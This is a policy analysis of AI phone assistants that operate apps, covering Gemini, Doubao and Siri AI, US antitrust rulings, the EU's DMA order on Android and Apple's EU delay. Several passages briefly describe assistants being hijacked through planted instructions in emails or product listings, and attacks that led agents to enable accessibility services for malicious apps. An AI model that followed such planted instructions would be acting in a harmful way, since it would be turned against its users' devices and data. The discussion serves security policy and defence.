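The two phones differ mainly in the scope of the assistant's permission. The Doubao assistant's INJECT_EVENTS permission covers every app on the phone, whereas Android Authority found in the system's code that Gemini's taps go to a virtual touchscreen belonging to the separate window.

| | Galaxy S26 with Gemini | First Doubao phone |
|---|---|---|
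| Permission | ACCESS_COMPUTER_CONTROL | INJECT_EVENTS |
| Where taps can go | Approved apps in the virtual window | Any app |
| Apps at launch | Six | Most apps, until ByteDance withdrew from WeChat, finance and some games |
| User's consent | Separately for each app | Explicit consent, by ByteDance's account |
| What enforces the limits | Android | ByteDance's own software |
| Where the model plans | Google's servers | ByteDance's servers |

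If an attacker hijacks Gemini, Android should still refuse to open the user's bank app unless that app is on the list and the user has approved it. The INJECT_EVENTS permission has no such restriction built in. However, the virtual window doesn't protect the approved apps, so a hijacked Gemini could still change an order in the food app it was meant to be using.

The two phones are more alike in how they interact with apps, since neither is known to label the assistant's taps. Google avoided a dispute like ByteDance's partly by starting with apps that earn money when somebody orders a meal or a ride, and by initially leaving out banking and private messaging, where the security objections in China were strongest.

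### Preinstallation, buttons and payments

Google makes Gemini easier to reach than any rival on most Android phones. The app comes preinstalled on some models, and a long press of the power button opens it on most, according to Google. Users can also open it by saying "Hey Google". In 2026 Google was finishing the switch from the older Google Assistant to Gemini on more than two billion devices (The Next Web's *The EU is about to tell Google that Gemini cannot have Android*).

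In April 2025, the Google executive Peter Fitzgerald testified in the US government's antitrust case over Google Search that the company had begun paying Samsung that January to preinstall Gemini. The deal gave Samsung a fixed monthly sum for each phone and a share of Gemini's advertising revenue.

Judge Amit Mehta dealt with such contracts in the remedies ruling of 2 September 2025. The case was about search, but Mehta included AI products so that Google couldn't use the same methods to dominate a market that might replace search. For the Gemini app, the ruling has these effects:

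- Google may not sign exclusive distribution contracts for it.
- Google may not require a phone maker to preinstall Gemini in return for a licence to the Play Store, or make payments for another Google app depend on Gemini's placement.
- Phone makers must be free to offer a rival's AI product at the same time.
- Google may still pay for preinstallation and placement. Mehta thought a ban on payments would badly hurt the companies that receive them.

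In December 2025 Mehta also set a one-year limit on contracts that make Google's search or AI products the default, so rivals get a regular chance to bid. Google appealed to the federal appeals court in Washington in January 2026, and the Justice Department and most of the states involved filed their own appeal in February. Google asked to suspend the orders on sharing search data, but not the limits on contracts, during the appeal.

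Samsung has already used its freedom to offer a second assistant. Galaxy S26 owners can open Perplexity by saying "Hey Plex" or holding the side button, and it works in some Samsung apps and a few apps from other companies, according to Samsung's *Galaxy AI Expands Multi-Agent Ecosystem To Give Users More Choice and Flexibility* (2026). But when Samsung launched the phone, its example of an assistant booking a taxi used Gemini (Samsung, 2026).

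Perplexity's button doesn't give its assistant access to Computer Control. Android lets only the phone's current default assistant use the feature, and only if that assistant is also on a separate approved list. In July 2026 the European Commission described Computer Control as reserved for Google's services. If so, a user who makes another company's assistant the default would lose Gemini's ability to operate apps and get no equivalent. The EU order addresses this, but the US ruling doesn't, because it regulates the terms of Google's contracts, not which permissions Google grants.

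Google replies that Android is "open by design" and that anyone can download a rival assistant. Kleidermacher and Liderman add that tens of millions of people use ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity on Android every day without leaving the app sandbox. They argue that only assistants vetted by Google or a phone maker should get deeper access, because other companies have less incentive to protect the device. This argument has some merit, since customers will blame the phone if an assistant empties their bank account. But it also means Google would vet companies that compete with Gemini, and being popular as a chatbot doesn't help a rival compete on tasks like ordering a taxi if it can't operate other apps.

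### Whittaker's argument about the system and the apps

Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, objects to the whole design. Her "blood-brain barrier" remark, made in a talk at the South by Southwest conference in March 2025, was about AI agents in general and came almost a year before Google announced Gemini's app control. Her example was an agent that finds a concert, buys tickets and tells the user's friends. It would need access to the browser, a payment card, the calendar and Signal, with something close to full control of the device. A model powerful enough to do this would probably run on a server, so the data would also leave the phone.

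For Signal, this undermines the main reason to use the service. Signal encrypts messages so that only the phones at each end can read them, but it has to decrypt them to put them on the screen. An assistant that reads the screen gets the text without breaking any encryption. Whittaker also argues, as quoted by Sacks, that agents end up "conjoining all of these separate services" and muddying their data. The assistant's maker could learn about both the concert in the calendar and the message sent through Signal, even though separate companies run those services.

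Google's design answers part of this objection. Gemini starts a task only when the user asks and can open only the apps the user has allowed, so Computer Control is much more limited than the agent Whittaker described. Google has also promised a separate switch for each app later in 2026, and says that outside experts audit important parts of its security software, some of which is open source.

But these protections depend on the phone owner's choices and on Google's list. The friends in a group chat have no say, and neither does Signal if Google decides to list it. An arrangement like KakaoTalk's would suit a private messenger better, but it would protect Signal's users only if Signal could also block Computer Control by declining to offer more functions.

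### Amazon and Meta's Muse

Amazon's objection appears to be at least partly commercial. 金 reports in a single sentence that Amazon blocked Muse, an AI assistant from Facebook's owner Meta, 13 days after launch, but doesn't give Amazon's reason or method. The block is consistent with Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity over a shopping agent, but it isn't evidence of a security flaw in Muse or of how Amazon would treat Gemini.

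Shopify, which provides software for online shops, connected its service to Muse instead. Shopify benefits when its merchants make a sale, wherever the customer started shopping, while Amazon also sells merchants advertising that an assistant could bypass.

Google has responded to app makers by saying that Gemini will bring them customers who are ready to buy. McCullough calls this "high-intent traffic" and argues that people sometimes like to browse and sometimes just want to get a task done. Starbucks has little reason to disagree because it makes its money selling coffee. A delivery app that charges restaurants for a place at the top of the screen has more to lose if people order without browsing, and Google hasn't offered to compensate it for lost revenue.

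## The EU order to open Android to rival assistants

On 16 July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to let other companies' assistants use the Android functions that Gemini uses. These include Computer Control, which operates apps in a separate window. Most of the changes are due by August 2027. Google says the order will help scammers and has appealed against it. Other critics complain that it lets Google decide which rivals are safe enough to compete.

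### The law and the Commission's reasons

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is a 2022 EU law that puts duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that other businesses depend on to reach customers. In September 2023 the European Commission designated Android and seven other Google services. Article 6(7) requires a gatekeeper to give other companies free and effective access to the operating system features that its own services use.

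The article doesn't explain what this means for an AI assistant, so on 27 January 2026 the Commission opened specification proceedings, which give it six months to spell out what a gatekeeper must do. It published draft measures for Android on 27 April and asked other companies for comments. The final decision is binding, but the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) explains that this procedure does not judge whether Google has broken the law and cannot lead to a fine. A fine would require a separate investigation.

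A second decision, issued the same day, requires Google to share search data with other search engines. Google criticises the two decisions together, but its warnings about people's private searches concern only the search decision.

Android matters to the European Commission because about 60% of European mobile users have an Android device. Google distributes Gemini on those devices and gives it deep access to the system, while an assistant that the user downloads gets almost none of that access. The Commission concluded that rivals could compete properly only if they could offer an equally powerful assistant.

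In *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, a paper for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, Scott Morton (2026) adds that people generally carry only one phone. Someone can install both ChatGPT and Gemini on an Android phone, but both depend on an operating system owned by Google, which makes Gemini. If Google withholds the Android function that ChatGPT needs to book a taxi, it gains a customer without having built a better assistant.

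Scott Morton compares this with Google's history in search. Google paid phone makers, browser developers and phone networks tens of billions of dollars a year to make its search engine the default, which left rivals without the queries they needed to improve. An AI company can also learn from how people use its assistant, so a rival that loses users may fall further behind. Scott Morton argues for acting early this time mainly because European and American authorities spent more than a decade trying to undo Google's power in search, largely without success.

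The comparison explains well how control of the phone could decide the market, but it doesn't prove that this is happening. Scott Morton accepts that competition is arguably stronger among AI companies than it was in search when Google began signing exclusive contracts. Many people also use rival chatbots on Android without any special access. The EU is betting that this will matter less once people expect an assistant to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. It can act on that prediction because the DMA's duties apply before anyone has proved harm to competition.

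### Eleven functions in four groups

The Commission's list follows the order in which an assistant works. The user calls it up (invocation), it finds out what the user is doing (context), it carries out the task (actions), and it needs computing power throughout (resources). Google may limit five of the 11 functions to certified assistants, and the order calls these five "restricted features".

| Group | Function | What a rival assistant gets | Restricted? |
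|---|---|---|---|
| Invocation | Home button or navigation handle | A long press opens it, with information about the current screen | No |
| Invocation | Wake words | The user can call it by voice, even with the display off | No |
| Context | Apps' stored data | Data on the phone that the app and the user have chosen to share | Yes |
| Context | Context-aware intelligence | Screen contents and sensor data, and a place to display suggestions | Yes |
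| Context | Ambient data | Live input from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | No |
| Actions | Structured integration | App Functions, and tasks in Google apps such as Gmail and Maps | Yes |
| Actions | Screen automation | The ability to operate apps in a background window | Yes |
| Actions | System integration | Control of settings such as brightness and Bluetooth | Yes |
| Resources | Android's on-device models | Gemini Nano models, with the performance Google's services get | No |
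| Resources | Its own on-device models | The same use of the phone's hardware as Google's models | No |
| Resources | Background execution | The ability to keep working while the user does something else | No |

Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis of the measures, counts 12 functions. The draft had 13, but the Commission dropped the separate function for proactive suggestions, although assistants can still make these through context-aware intelligence. The remaining difference seems to arise because the analysis counts access to Google's own apps separately, while the Commission includes it in structured integration.

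Google must provide all 11 functions for free, including on phones from other manufacturers. It can't limit access to the phone's default assistant, as Scott Morton says Android currently does with apps' stored data. It also has to give rivals documentation and a chance to test their products. When Google adds something new to a function, rivals must get it at the same time as Gemini.

Opening up wake words might benefit others besides the large AI companies. Timothy Nibeaudeau develops the Android app for Home Assistant, software that controls lights and other home devices. In *A big win for Android interoperability* (2026), Nibeaudeau writes that the Commission asked for his organisation's views, and that the organisation complained about Google limiting wake-word detection to Gemini. Under the order, a user could eventually say one wake word to have Home Assistant turn off the lights and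 another to have a different assistant order dinner, without changing any settings in between.

Even this part of the order drew objections. *Comments to the European Commission Regarding Its Proposed Measures for Interoperability* (2026), by the American think tank ITIF, criticises the draft rules on wake words and the home button. Apple (2026), which is subject to the same article of the law, warned that voice activation could record people by accident or without authorisation. That is a fair concern about any device that listens for a wake word, including "Hey Google".

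Phone makers can still preinstall an assistant, make it the default and charge its developer for the position. They can also change Android, as long as the changes don't prevent rivals from using the 11 functions. Google has to do the technical work and can't pass it on to the manufacturers. The Commission says the order requires only what a device can already support, so a cheap phone without a chip for wake words doesn't need one.

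This reduces phone makers' power as well as Google's. Samsung can decide which assistant its customers see first, but it will no longer be able to reserve the deepest access for its chosen partners. Google objects to this change in its first response to the order, *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans*, because phone makers currently help vet the assistants that get such access.

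App developers gain less from the order. The Commission mentions no right for them to refuse screen automation, so a delivery company that tolerates Gemini may have to deal with several other assistants. The Commission expects developers to benefit because additional assistants will bring them customers, but an app that sells advertising could lose more as the number of assistants grows.

Google might also keep some indirect control over apps. Computer Control works only with apps on Google's list, and the order entitles rivals to the same access as Gemini. If Google applies that list to every assistant, it will still decide which food delivery apps they can operate.

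### A rival assistant applies for screen automation

Suppose a small company in Lyon has an assistant that answers questions well but can't operate other apps. It wants the assistant to order groceries while the user does something else, which requires screen automation. Because that is a restricted feature, the company has to go through these steps:

1. **Draft terms.** Google must publish its draft conditions by 1 February 2027. The company and the Commission can both comment on them.
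2. **Final terms.** Google must publish the final conditions by 1 May 2027 and accept applications from that day.
3. **Application.** The company applies to Google or to an independent certifier. It has to show, among other things, that its assistant can reason well enough to act on what a user wants, and that it is "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". It also needs procedures for keeping up with newly discovered weaknesses in AI.
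4. **Assessment.** The certifier has four weeks. If the company applies on 1 May, it should have an answer by 29 May.
5. **Access.** Google must open screen automation in Android 18, and by 1 August 2027 at the latest. Each user then decides whether to let the assistant use it.

The Lyon company could therefore have its certificate about nine weeks before the final deadline. Applying early would be wise, because the four weeks start only when the certifier receives the application, and a refusal in July would probably mean missing the launch.

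Google may set conditions on privacy, security and integrity, but no further commercial conditions. It can't refuse a company on the grounds that the company's assistant would take users away from Gemini, and it has to apply the same objective conditions to everyone.

According to Wolters Kluwer, Google can temporarily suspend an assistant if it has a "consistent body of evidence" that the assistant's practices could cause users serious and immediate harm. It can also revoke the assistant's certificate. The company that makes the assistant could appeal against the decision, but Google appoints the body that hears the appeal.

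That wording works well for an assistant whose maker secretly copies bank details. It is less clear how it applies when researchers discover that a malicious product listing can hijack an honest maker's assistant. A flaw is not obviously a "practice", although the assistant may no longer meet the condition that it be hardened against such attacks. Google should settle this in its terms, because published research suggests that such flaws will be much more common than dishonest makers.

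The terms also need to cover updates. The Lyon company might replace the AI model on its server a month after passing the assessment, and the new model could be easier to mislead. Repeating the four-week assessment for every small change would cause constant delays, but the certificate would be nearly worthless without any retesting. China's industry ministry faces the same problem with its tests for phones with preinstalled agents.

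The European Commission gives a deadline for the assessment but mentions none for appeals, so an appeal could take so long that winning it would make little difference. A large company could survive a three-month suspension, but the Lyon company might lose most of its customers before it won.

### Access to the microphone, camera and screen

Google set out its detailed objections on 5 August 2026 in the blog post by its security executives Dave Kleidermacher and Eugene Liderman. They welcome the certification of some functions but are alarmed that it does not cover ambient data. They write that Google would have to offer any app live input from the microphone, camera and screen, and that malware authors want this kind of continuous, hidden access.

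The Commission responds that other assistants get these inputs "under the same conditions for user consent and awareness as apply to Google". This contradicts the claim that their access would be hidden, unless Google's access is hidden too. EU data protection law also still applies. Ordinary Android apps can already request access to the microphone and camera, so the main change is that they could use them, and the screen, as continuously as Google's services do.

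Even so, this is Google's strongest objection. Consent protects people only if they understand what they are agreeing to, and criminals using banking trojans obtain it easily. An app that can see the screen can steal a two-factor code without pressing anything.

The line between restricted and unrestricted functions is also hard to explain. An assistant may need a certificate to turn off Bluetooth, but not to receive a live feed from the microphone. It may need one to use screen contents for suggestions through context-aware intelligence, but not to receive the screen contents as ambient data. The Commission says it allowed restrictions because some functions are sensitive, and a continuous view of the screen seems to be one of them.

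Google can reduce the danger without excluding any assistant, because the order allows safeguards as long as they apply equally to Gemini. For example, Android could show a clear signal whenever an assistant is reading the screen and end that access after a set time. The DMA also allows a gatekeeper to take strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect the integrity of its system, although the Commission would probably object to a measure that mainly inconvenienced rivals.

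### The user's way around certification

Kleidermacher and Liderman also object to the requirement that users be able to bypass certification and give any app restricted features, such as screen automation. A scammer could talk a victim through the bypass over the phone.

In its public explanation of the order, the Commission doesn't mention a bypass and says only that users decide which AI services can access particular features. Google's post is partisan and leaves out the most important details, such as how many steps the bypass would take, what warnings Android could display, and whether Google could still block an app it knew to be malicious.

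There are good reasons to have some kind of bypass. A hobbyist who writes an assistant for a disabled relative can't be expected to go through a professional security assessment. Without a bypass, phone owners also couldn't choose to use an assistant that a certifier had refused. Android already lets owners override its restrictions on apps from outside app stores, and Google defends that freedom as part of Android's openness.

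The bypass would also give criminals less new power than Google implies, because a downloaded app can already get similar access through the accessibility service. Screen automation could be safer than the accessibility service if Android still requires the user's approval for each app and confines the assistant to a separate window. But screen automation is designed to work in the background, where a victim is less likely to notice it.

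To support its warning, Google's post cites an estimate by the Global Anti-Scam Alliance that people lost $442 billion to scams in one year, and a Malwarebytes survey in which 44% of respondents encountered a mobile scam every day. These figures show that scammers are numerous and persuasive, which is relevant because a scammer could persuade a user to turn off a safeguard. They do not measure the extra risk from the order, because none of them is specific to assistants that operate apps.

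The design of the bypass will therefore matter more than its existence. A setting that took effect only after a day's wait would be much harder to exploit than a single button in a pop-up, which would be dangerous, because phone scams usually depend on rushing the victim. The order forbids "unnecessarily cumbersome settings", so Google would have to show that the wait was necessary, and it could make a good case by citing the experience with banking trojans.

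### Outside certifiers and the experts who support Google

Third, Google objects to letting independent organisations, which the order calls trusted certification authorities, certify assistants in its place. Kleidermacher and Liderman write that an assistant could get access this way "without any oversight by Google or device manufacturers". They want outside experts to contribute to assessments, but they want Google to keep the final decision.

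The measures leave Google some oversight of rival assistants. According to Wolters Kluwer, Google approves the certifiers, can revoke any certificate and can suspend a dangerous assistant. It cannot veto an assistant before an outside certifier admits it. Google would have some reason to want a veto, since it sees attacks across Android that a laboratory wouldn't know about. But it could share that information with the certifiers, and Gemini's competitors have good reason to prefer that someone other than Google examine their assistants.

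Google's post ends with 12 outside experts who support its call to consult security professionals. Several of them work for companies that test or certify products:

| Signatory | Employer | Employer's business |
|---|---|---|
| Rubén Lirio | DEKRA | Testing and certification |
| Jose Ruiz | Applus+ Laboratories | Testing and certification |
| Sergio Casanova | SGS | Testing and certification |
| Wouter Slegers | TrustCB | Certification |

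These people know the subject well, and their employers could also earn money from assessing assistants. They therefore benefit if more functions need certification, as Google wants for ambient data. On the third objection, their interest conflicts with Google's, because an independent certifier's approval is worth more if Google can't overrule it. They have a financial stake in the issue, but it doesn't fully explain their support for Google's post.

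The signatories also supported only consultation with experts, so that Europeans don't end up with weaker protection than other people. They didn't necessarily agree with every objection in the post. Ruiz, for example, writes that achieving both competition and cybersecurity is "not only possible, but essential".

The harshest quotation in the post is about the April draft of the order, before the Commission added the system of restricted features. David Rogers, who runs the security company Copper Horse, called the Commission's proposals "dangerous for the security of every citizen of this world". He still signed the August post, so the change evidently didn't remove all his concerns.

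Security specialists had asked for something similar to the order's restricted features. *The DMA Compliance Trap*, an April 2026 briefing from the think tank EPICENTER, proposed giving every app basic access but reserving deep system access for apps certified under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. The final order also has two levels of access, but Google writes the conditions for the higher one.

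Google argues that the order conflicts with the Cyber Resilience Act, which requires manufacturers to make products secure by design and by default. According to DEKRA, the problem is that the law behind the order opens powerful functions to outside agents, while the Act is meant to minimize a device's exposure. The Commission replies that the Act still applies, which doesn't remove the tension. However, Google can comply with both laws by keeping each function off until the user turns it on.

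Some observers regard the security arguments as mostly tactical. Colville (2026), in *Google and Apple's Anti-DMA Lobbying Strategy Goes All-in on Security and Privacy*, treats them as a campaign by two companies that would both lose control under the law. Google has an obvious commercial interest, and it objects more to rivals' access to the screen than to Gemini's. But researchers have demonstrated attacks that work whatever Google's motives are, and the objection about ambient data is a good one no matter who makes it.

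The Commission's public reply was less specific than the criticism. The day after the decision, the EU's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, told reporters that consumers could be "absolutely reassured on the privacy of the data that they share" (Hirst, 2026, *Consumers need not fear Google’s DMA privacy claims, EU’s Ribera says*). That may address the worry about search data, but not the worry that an app will trick someone into sharing a live view of their screen.

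### The complaint that Google keeps too much control

Wolters Kluwer's criticism is nearly the opposite of Google's. It argues that the five restricted features are almost exactly the ones a rival most needs, because they let an assistant understand what the user is doing and act on it. Until it is certified, a rival may be able to answer when the user calls it but not carry out the tasks that make Gemini attractive.

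The conditions also leave much to the examiner's judgement. Anyone can check whether Android gives two assistants the same permission, but it is much harder to check whether Google was right to find that one of them lacked sufficiently "advanced reasoning capabilities" or protection against attacks. The analysis also compares Google's power of suspension with its existing ability to disable apps remotely, which has sometimes affected harmless apps.

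Google's own post unintentionally strengthens this criticism. Kleidermacher and Liderman note that standards for AI agents are at an early stage, and that a European baseline standard from December 2025 doesn't yet cover risks specific to agents. They present this as a reason for Google to keep control, but it also means that Google will be writing a test for its competitors with no accepted standard against which others could check that test.

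One solution would be to base the security part of the assessment on published attacks. Researchers have already built sets of misleading messages, fake buttons and malicious pop-ups, and a certifier could test every applicant against them and require a minimum score. Gemini should take the same test, with the results made public. If Gemini failed, either the pass mark would be too high or Gemini would not be safe enough to have the access it already has. Developers can prepare for a fixed test, so certifiers would have to keep adding new attacks.

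The analysis also finds that the order contradicts an earlier one. In March 2025 the Commission told Apple how to open the iPhone's functions to other companies' connected devices, also under Article 6(7). That article lets a gatekeeper protect the "integrity" of its operating system but doesn't mention users' security or privacy. The Commission reasoned that lawmakers had considered and rejected allowing security and privacy as justifications.

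In the Apple decision, the Commission said that the choice of who benefits from the law "cannot be left to the discretion of the gatekeeper", and that a gatekeeper can't exclude other companies just because it doesn't trust them. It considered trust a subjective judgement that outsiders could not verify. Yet the Android order lets Google examine whether a developer keeps up with new weaknesses and has suitable procedures, which comes close to asking whether the developer can be trusted.

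Wolters Kluwer thinks the most likely explanation is that the Commission sees AI agents as a different kind of risk from headphones and watches. The research on hijacked assistants supports that view, since an instruction planted in an email can make an assistant open a shopping app, which headphones can't do.

But a greater risk doesn't by itself change what "integrity" means. Part of the new system may fit even the strict definition. When Qian and colleagues attacked open-source agents, some of the agents switched on Android's accessibility service for a malicious app, which weakens the operating system itself. A test against such attacks protects integrity in a fairly literal sense. If an assistant is tricked into sending a private message to a stranger, the operating system remains intact. A test against that protects the user's privacy, and the Commission said in 2025 that this was not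 a valid reason.

The Commission had published its measures but not its full reasoning when the analysis appeared on 22 July, so it may have an explanation. The newer approach seems better policy, because it would be strange for a law to let Google protect Android's code but not the person using the phone. The drawback is that Apple and other gatekeepers can now ask for the same latitude.

The final order also makes it harder for rivals to see whether Google is complying. The draft required Google to provide public versions of all its progress reports, including monthly ones. Google must now provide a public version of only the final report on each function, unless the Commission asks for the others. Rivals are usually the first to notice that a function doesn't work properly, so the Commission is giving up some of their help in checking compliance.

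The draft also often specified the programming interface that Google had to open, while the final version more often specifies the result. For wake words, for example, Google no longer has to create or open a particular interface, but it must let rivals register their own sound model. This leaves Google free to improve Android's design, and Google can't satisfy the order with an interface that works poorly. But the Commission will have to test whether a rival's assistant performs as well as Gemini, which takes more staff and skill than checking that an interface exists.

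### The appeal and the timetable

Google announced on 29 September 2026 that it had appealed against both July decisions. Oliver Bethell, its senior director for competition, said the decisions would "weaken vital security protections on Android", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data*. Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data* reports that the case is before the General Court in Luxembourg, the lower of the EU's two main courts.

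Bethell's warning of "irreversible harm", which made headlines such as Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026), was about people's search histories. Google's claim about Android is that it is already open and that the order makes it less secure.

An appeal to the EU courts doesn't automatically suspend a decision, so Google has to keep preparing unless a judge orders otherwise. Such cases often take years, and rivals could be using the functions long before a judgment. If Google then won, it could in theory withdraw access from assistants that people had come to rely on.

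The final order gives Google seven months longer to open most functions than the April draft, which set a deadline of 1 January 2027. Google has until 1 August 2028, with Android 19, to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once. By then, users will have had two more years to form a habit of using Gemini. Scott Morton considers simultaneous listening important because it would let people use several assistants side by side, which makes it harder for Google to control a single default.

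Google could also respond by taking functions away from Gemini. Daring Fireball's *The European Commission Ruled Months Ago That Google’s Integration of Gemini* (2026) argues that the Commission can enforce only equal treatment, and that Google could most easily provide it by withdrawing Gemini's deep integration from the EU. Apple has chosen to withhold its new Siri there, but Google would have to remove features from phones people have already bought and give up some of its advantage over rivals in a market where most phones run Android. Google has announced no such plan.

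The draft conditions for certification are due by 1 February 2027 and will give the first clear indication of how Google intends to comply. They should show whether a company like the one in Lyon can realistically qualify, and how Google proposes to judge an assistant's defences against attacks that have sometimes succeeded against Google's own assistant.

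## Apple's decision to withhold the new Siri in the EU

Google put Gemini on European phones and has now been ordered to open Android to rival assistants. When Apple introduced Siri AI, a rebuilt version of Siri, on 8 June 2026, it said that iPhone and iPad users in the EU would not get it with iOS 27. Apple blames the DMA, which would require it to give rival assistants equivalent access to the iPhone. The European Commission says that nothing in the law prevents the launch.

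### What Siri AI can do in other apps

Siri AI can search the user's messages, emails and photos, answer questions about what is on the screen, and carry out actions in apps. Apple (2026) gives the example of a user who receives a text about a potluck dinner, discusses with Siri what to bring, and adds a recipe to the Notes app. Siri AI can also find a restaurant that a friend recommended in a message. It can search another company's app this way only if the developer connects the app to Spotlight, Apple's search index.

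Siri AI acts in other companies' apps through the App Intents that their developers offer. An action normally has 30 seconds to finish. According to Cassinelli, developers can extend this limit for longer tasks, which then appear in a live status display, and can make sure a cancelled task ends cleanly.

Apple describes nothing like Google's Computer Control, so developers seem to have more control over Siri AI's actions than over Gemini's. They may have less control over what Siri AI reads. Apple promises answers about content on the screen, but it doesn't explain in its announcement whether a private messaging app can hide its chats from Siri AI. The announcement also doesn't list the actions that need the user's confirmation.

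Siri AI runs on Apple Foundation Models, partly on the phone and partly on Apple's servers. Apple and Google announced in January 2026 that the new generation of these models would be based on Gemini, so Google helps supply an assistant that competes with its own.

Apple promises that its servers don't store personal data or make it accessible to anyone, including Apple, and that outside experts can verify this at any time. This is a stronger assurance than ByteDance's promise about screen images, but it doesn't cover what a hijacked assistant might send to someone else.

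### The talks and the announcement

Apple had withheld AI features from the EU before. Apple Intelligence, its first set of AI features, launched elsewhere in October 2024 and reached EU iPhones in April 2025 (Stan, 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*).

This time Apple negotiated with the Commission for several months before the announcement. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) describes its main proposal, the Trusted System Agent, as an intermediary through which other assistants could safely use the same features as Siri AI. Apple wanted to launch Siri AI in the EU and phase in the intermediary over 18 months. The Commission rejected this and, by Apple's account, every other proposal.

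Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier responded the next day that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only", Newsday reported. He also said Apple had asked for an exemption from its duties for at least 18 months, which was "not an option", according to Il Sole 24 Ore. The Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* adds that such an exemption would be illegal and might have entrenched Apple's position in AI before rivals could compete.

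Apple's and the Commission's accounts conflict less than they seem to, because both describe a period of about 18 months in which Siri AI would have had access that its rivals lacked. Apple calls this a gradual rollout, and the Commission calls it an exemption. The law allows Apple to launch Siri AI, but only on a condition that Apple wasn't ready to meet.

Apple and the Commission disagree more seriously about the Trusted System Agent, which Apple presents as a complete solution. The Commission maintains that Apple never developed a concrete proposal that would comply. Bloomberg's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU, Says Regulators Won't Engage* (2026) reports that Apple's plan would have protected privacy by limiting the data that assistants could access. This could be a reasonable safeguard if the same limits applied to Siri AI, but if they applied only to rivals, those rivals would have had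 worse access than Siri AI.

Outsiders can't check which it was. According to Gadget Hacks, the technical details of the intermediary are not yet public. In *DMA compliance assessment of Apple's "Siri AI" and the "Trusted System Agent"*, Biehler (2026) asked the Commission for its correspondence with Apple, the minutes of their meetings and its assessments of the proposal, but the Commission refused.

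### Where the dispute stands in December 2026

The tone between Apple and EU regulators improved quickly. Apple's Tim Cook and the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, held a video call on 30 June. *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold 'constructive' talks* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the call three weeks after Apple had accused regulators of refusing to engage constructively. The two sides didn't reach an agreement in time for the launch.

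Apple released Siri AI to the public in English on 14 September, still as a beta. Engadget's *Siri AI will be available in French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish* reported that five more languages would follow in October. EU users could use it on a Mac or a Vision Pro headset but not on an iPhone or iPad. In its launch announcement, Apple also promised it to Apple Watch users in the EU, but the watch needs a paired iPhone with Siri AI, according to Apple's statement on the DMA. Apple's Irish website later listed the watch among the excluded products.

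In early October, the Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman estimated that the delay would last about five more months at best (van Genabith, 2026, *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa*). On 13 October, Apple added a line to its small print about working constructively with the EU to find a way forward (Schwuchow, 2026, *Apple äußert sich zu Siri AI in der EU*).

The most hopeful report since then, mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026), relays a podcaster's account of being told at an Apple event that the outlook was better than the small print suggested. The site guesses that Siri AI will reach the EU with iOS 27.5 in spring 2027. Apple's list of announcements up to 18 November includes no such launch, and neither side has publicly announced an agreement since. At the beginning of December, EU iPhone owners still had no release date.

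Eighteen months from the June announcement would be December 2027. If Siri AI launches much earlier, such as in the spring, either Apple has built the access for rivals faster than it planned, or the Commission has accepted some kind of gradual opening after all.

### Apple's security argument

Apple argues that the Commission's reading of the DMA would give any AI system "nearly unlimited access" to a user's device. It says an assistant could read and send messages, make purchases, open files and act in any app without the user being able to follow and control what it did. According to Apple, researchers have already shown that hijacked AI systems can steal passwords and photos and permanently change files and account settings.

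Apple's statement doesn't name any of these researchers or describe an experiment, though the published attacks on Gemini and on open-source agents support its general warning. Kleidermacher and Liderman quoted the statement in Google's defence, but this added no new evidence.

The evidence also applies to Siri AI, which Apple built to read emails. An email that can mislead ChatGPT might mislead Siri AI too. To justify keeping rivals out, Apple would have to show that their assistants are easier to hijack than Siri AI, or that it could limit the damage from a hijacked Siri AI but not from a hijacked rival. Its statement includes no test results for either claim.

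One version of Apple's second claim is plausible. Apple designed Siri AI to act through App Intents, and it controls both the assistant and the operating system, so it can fix a flaw in either. An outside assistant with broad powers over other apps could do more harm if hijacked, and Apple couldn't fix a flaw on its developer's servers. But this argument supports giving outside assistants the same narrow access as Siri AI, which the DMA would allow.

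"Nearly unlimited access" also looks exaggerated given the certification that the Commission allowed for Android five weeks later. Apple's fear is more justified for ambient data, which the certification doesn't cover. The Android order doesn't bind Apple, but it's the best available guide to what the Commission might accept on the iPhone.

### Safety as a reason for exclusivity

A company that owns both a phone's operating system and an assistant benefits from keeping other assistants out, whatever reason it gives. The Commission makes this argument in its public answer, writing that it is not for Apple "to decide who gets to innovate". Apple's commercial interest is a reason to examine how it responds to the same danger elsewhere, but it doesn't prove that Apple's warning is false.

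Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* argues that Apple's security argument is unconvincing because Siri AI is available on the Mac, a more open system. Apple can answer that launching Siri AI on the Mac doesn't oblige it under the DMA to give anyone else the same access, because the EU has not designated the Mac's operating system as a gatekeeper service, as Lefebvre (2026) explains in *Siri AI en Europe*.

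That answer became less convincing in November, when Google released a version of Gemini that can operate a Mac. MacRumors reports that it clicks, types and fills in forms across apps, files and websites while the user does something else. Apple could reasonably want stricter rules for phones, which people carry everywhere and use to receive security codes, but it already tolerates a rival assistant on the Mac doing much of what it considers too dangerous on an iPhone.

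Apple's choice of words also suggests that it wanted to influence the public. Siri AI is unavailable in China too, but there Apple said only, in one neutral sentence, that it was working through regulatory requirements. For the EU, it published a separate statement accusing regulators of an extreme interpretation and of failing to acknowledge risks. Nicolas (2026), in *Siri AI (nicht) in Europa*, reports that critics saw a deliberate strategy to pressure Brussels, and Gurman took a similar view. Apple's marketing chief, Greg Joswiak, denied that the delay was meant as a punishment.

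mobiFlip has another explanation, which is that Siri AI wasn't finished and the EU made a convenient villain. The site points out that many languages were missing. This may be part of the reason German users had to wait, but it doesn't explain why Apple withheld the English version from Ireland or the French version from France.

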